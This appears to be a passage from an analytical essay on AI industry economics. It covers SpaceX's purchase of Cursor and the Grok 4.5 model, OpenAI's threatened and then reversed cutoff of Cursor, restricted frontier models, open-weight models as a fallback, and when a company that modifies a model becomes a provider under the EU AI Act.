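SpaceX claimed that the model outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. But Musk called it only "roughly comparable" to the older Opus 4.7, though much faster, according to The Information. SpaceX also claimed that the model was more efficient, using 1.9 million tokens per task, compared with 6.2 million for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 million for Claude Fable 5, according to *Model Drop*, a newsletter post about the launch.

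It is tempting to credit Cursor's data for all this, but several other things changed at the same time:

- *The base model.* Grok 4.5 didn't start from Kimi. Musk wrote in a post copied by Backlist that a Grok base model with 1.5 trillion parameters had received "a lot of Cursor data" in supplementary training. This may be the base of Grok 4.5, though the post doesn't name it.
- *The compute.* SpaceX trained the model on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*, and also invested in filtering its data.
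- *The tasks.* Cursor says that the training mix was broader than Composer's. RL covered data science, finance and law as well as software.

SpaceX could measure the value of Cursor's data by training two copies of the same base model with the same compute, giving one Cursor's records and the other an equal amount of ordinary code. Comparing Grok 4.5 with Composer 2.5 or an earlier Grok can't replace this experiment, because those models differ in more than one way. Later versions don't help much either, since Cursor attributes the improvements in Grok 4.7 to both a larger base model and a longer training run on harder tasks.

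The wider rankings suggest a limit to how useful Cursor's data can be. Anthropic and OpenAI lead without owning Cursor, although both can learn from the users of their own coding agents. In August, The Information reported on Musk's first address to Cursor's staff under a headline about Grok falling behind. Customer records and one of the world's largest computing clusters were evidently not enough to give SpaceX the lead within a few months.

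The evidence about compute is more direct, because Cursor said it was short of compute and then accepted a deal that relieved the shortage. But this shows only what one company needed to make a bigger model. Cursor's Composer 2.5 had already come close to the leading coding agents, and it was built on a base model that anyone could download.

Any advantage from the data also reached Cursor's competitors quickly. On 28 July, less than three weeks after the launch, GitHub (2026) began offering Grok 4.5 in Copilot and praised its results on coding tasks in the terminal. Programmers who had never used Cursor could now benefit from its data, which helps the technology spread but does less to protect Cursor.

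### What happened on 12 November

On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. Their contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would get no new models before then.

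OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms. After Musk bought Twitter, it broke a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service through *distillation*, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. An application company that offers many developers' models and also trains its own is in an awkward position, because its records of programmers at work may be full of those models' outputs.

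On 12 November, OpenAI temporarily extended access to its models without giving an end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November. Two days later, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a reversal of the August decision. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including GPT-6 Astra.

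The agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, but the companies haven't disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may want the revenue from a popular coding tool before its stock market listing, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

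A real cutoff would have hurt Cursor but probably not destroyed it. Its customers could still have chosen Claude, Gemini and Grok, as tbreak pointed out. They could also have kept using OpenAI's models by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own API key, a password that identifies the paying account. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, warned that this wouldn't preserve several of the editor's most convenient features, because they send their requests through Cursor's own account.

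The law offered Cursor little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Europe's rules on switching between cloud providers protect customers who choose to switch, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

The market research firm IDC (2026) argued in September that OpenAI was using access to its models to hurt competitors, since its own Codex would gain if a leading alternative harness lost those models. The December agreement counts against the strongest form of that argument, because OpenAI apparently preferred to keep selling through Grok Build once it had better terms. Even so, Cursor had become vulnerable to losing OpenAI's models because a rival developer bought it. An independent application company is a safer customer for every model developer, and one that sells itself to a developer risks losing access to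 the others' models.

Most outside companies face a more routine loss of access. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models on 11 December 2026 after six months' notice, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. Customers keep their training data, but they have to repeat the training on another model and test the result. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini is also more expensive, at $1 per million input tokens instead of $0.25, and $5 per million output tokens instead of $2.

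### Acquisitions, hiring and new laboratories

Cursor is an unusually large example of an outside company joining a bigger one. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, a start-up whose general-purpose agent ran on other companies' models. Like Cursor, Manus had attracted many users with a good workflow, and a model developer wanted that workflow for itself. In January 2026 the Chinese authorities opened a review of the sale, so governments can also influence who owns an application company.

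A developer may be able to absorb an outside advance by hiring the person behind it instead of buying a company. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that had become hugely popular within weeks. The project was to continue under a foundation, and anyone can still copy and change its code, but OpenAI gained the person most likely to have the next idea. When one person can build a harness, hiring that person costs much less than a $60 billion purchase.

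Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annualised revenue in August, which The Information reported as $150 million. The price makes more sense if Nvidia values the site's position as the place where developers publish open-weight models and other companies find them. Nvidia has a reason to keep the site open to everyone, because it sells chips to people who run those models. But it also makes its own models and could give them better placement on the site.

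Some leading researchers have taken another route by founding laboratories that don't depend on existing language models. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs is working on world models, and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence aims to develop AI without human data. No model supplier can cut these companies off, but they still need compute and investors.

Staying independent can be expensive if a company has to buy its own computing capacity. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, an open-source AI start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for capacity in the Colossus 2 data centre from July 2026 to the end of 2029. The total is about $6.3 billion over 42 months. The $1.03 billion that AMI Labs has raised would cover less than seven months at that rate.

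Reflection's contract is also evidence that a company can get SpaceX's compute without selling itself to SpaceX. But SpaceX trains competing models, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Reflection's independence could be as fragile as Cursor's access to OpenAI.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A developer can't cut off access to a model whose parameters another company has already downloaded. That made Kimi K2.5 a safer starting point for Cursor's Composer than a fine-tuned version of GPT-5 would have been. Cursor could train all of Kimi K2.5's parameters, run the resulting model wherever it found cheap chips, and keep using it for as long as it wanted.

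The main drawback of open-weight models is that they lag behind the best models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models roughly matched the best models from about four months earlier. If a company then spends three months adapting an open-weight model, its product will start out about seven months behind in general ability. The product then has to make up the difference in its own field, as Composer nearly did in coding.

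Epoch AI's estimate is seven months old, and the widening gap on Artificial Analysis' index suggests that the lag may have grown since. The lag matters much less for routine office work than for an agent that works alone for days.

Outsiders also depend on someone continuing to publish good models. As of October, Moonshot hadn't released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a company that had built its product around the Kimi series would have had to wait or switch to another base model. Switching means repeating the continued pretraining and RL on the new base, but the environments, graders and customer records carry over, and these are probably the more valuable part. Amazon's Ergo gives outsiders another base of about the same size.

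Cursor was planning to leave this route before SpaceX bought it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company was already training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware. An outside company that succeeds at this becomes a model developer by the usual definition, so its history is weak evidence that a company can lead while remaining an outsider.

### Models that outsiders can't build on

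Open-weight models matter more when developers restrict access to their best models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations because of the model's ability to find and exploit security holes. In September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. It limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported at the time, and the version it released more widely refuses advanced cyber requests.

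Cursor's dispute with OpenAI happened while this was going on. OpenAI gave Astra's capabilities as one reason for caution about SpaceX, and Cursor's built-in selection of models didn't include Astra until December, about three months after the first customers got it. That is a long time for an application company to offer an older model than its competitors do.

Such restrictions hold outsiders back in at least three ways. Some companies can't get the model at all. Others get a version that lacks certain abilities, so a security start-up, for example, can't test the full model in its harness. Even a company with full access has to accept limits on using the outputs to train its own model. Meanwhile, the developer's engineers can try new workflows on the strongest model for months before anyone else can use it.

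This weakens one of the best arguments for outside organisations, that thousands of them will discover abilities the developer never looked for. They can only explore the models they can use, so if developers release their strongest models later and to fewer people, outsiders will do more of their exploring on models that are behind the frontier. There may still be good safety reasons for these restrictions, since a model that can attack computer networks is dangerous if used carelessly.

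### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

A company that trains someone else's model may also take on legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on it, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider too if

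*C*(modification) > ⅓ × *C*(original)

where *C* is training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

Composer 2 is a good case for seeing how this works. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. Cursor trained the same 32 billion active parameters as Moonshot, so a token cost it about as much in continued pretraining as it had cost Moonshot. If Cursor had done nothing else, it would have crossed the line at about a third of the tokens in Kimi's own training. Suppose that Moonshot used 15 trillion tokens. The limit would then be 5 trillion, or

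6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

RL also uses compute, so it reduces the number of pretraining tokens Cursor could use before reaching the one-third limit. An accounting firm that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand past cases will stay far below that limit. But a company that keeps increasing its RL, as Cursor did between versions, could reach the limit while still using another company's base model.

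The duties of a new provider cover only its modification. Cursor, for example, would have to document the code and tasks it added, but wouldn't have to reconstruct what Moonshot did. If the original model falls in the systemic-risk category, the new provider also has to notify the Commission and to assess and reduce the risks of its version, which is a much heavier burden for a small company.

This rule doesn't apply to companies that change only the harness, because they leave the model's parameters unchanged, though the finished product may have to meet other parts of the Act. SpaceX can't use the rule to avoid responsibility for Grok, because it trained the base model and is therefore the provider of the whole model.
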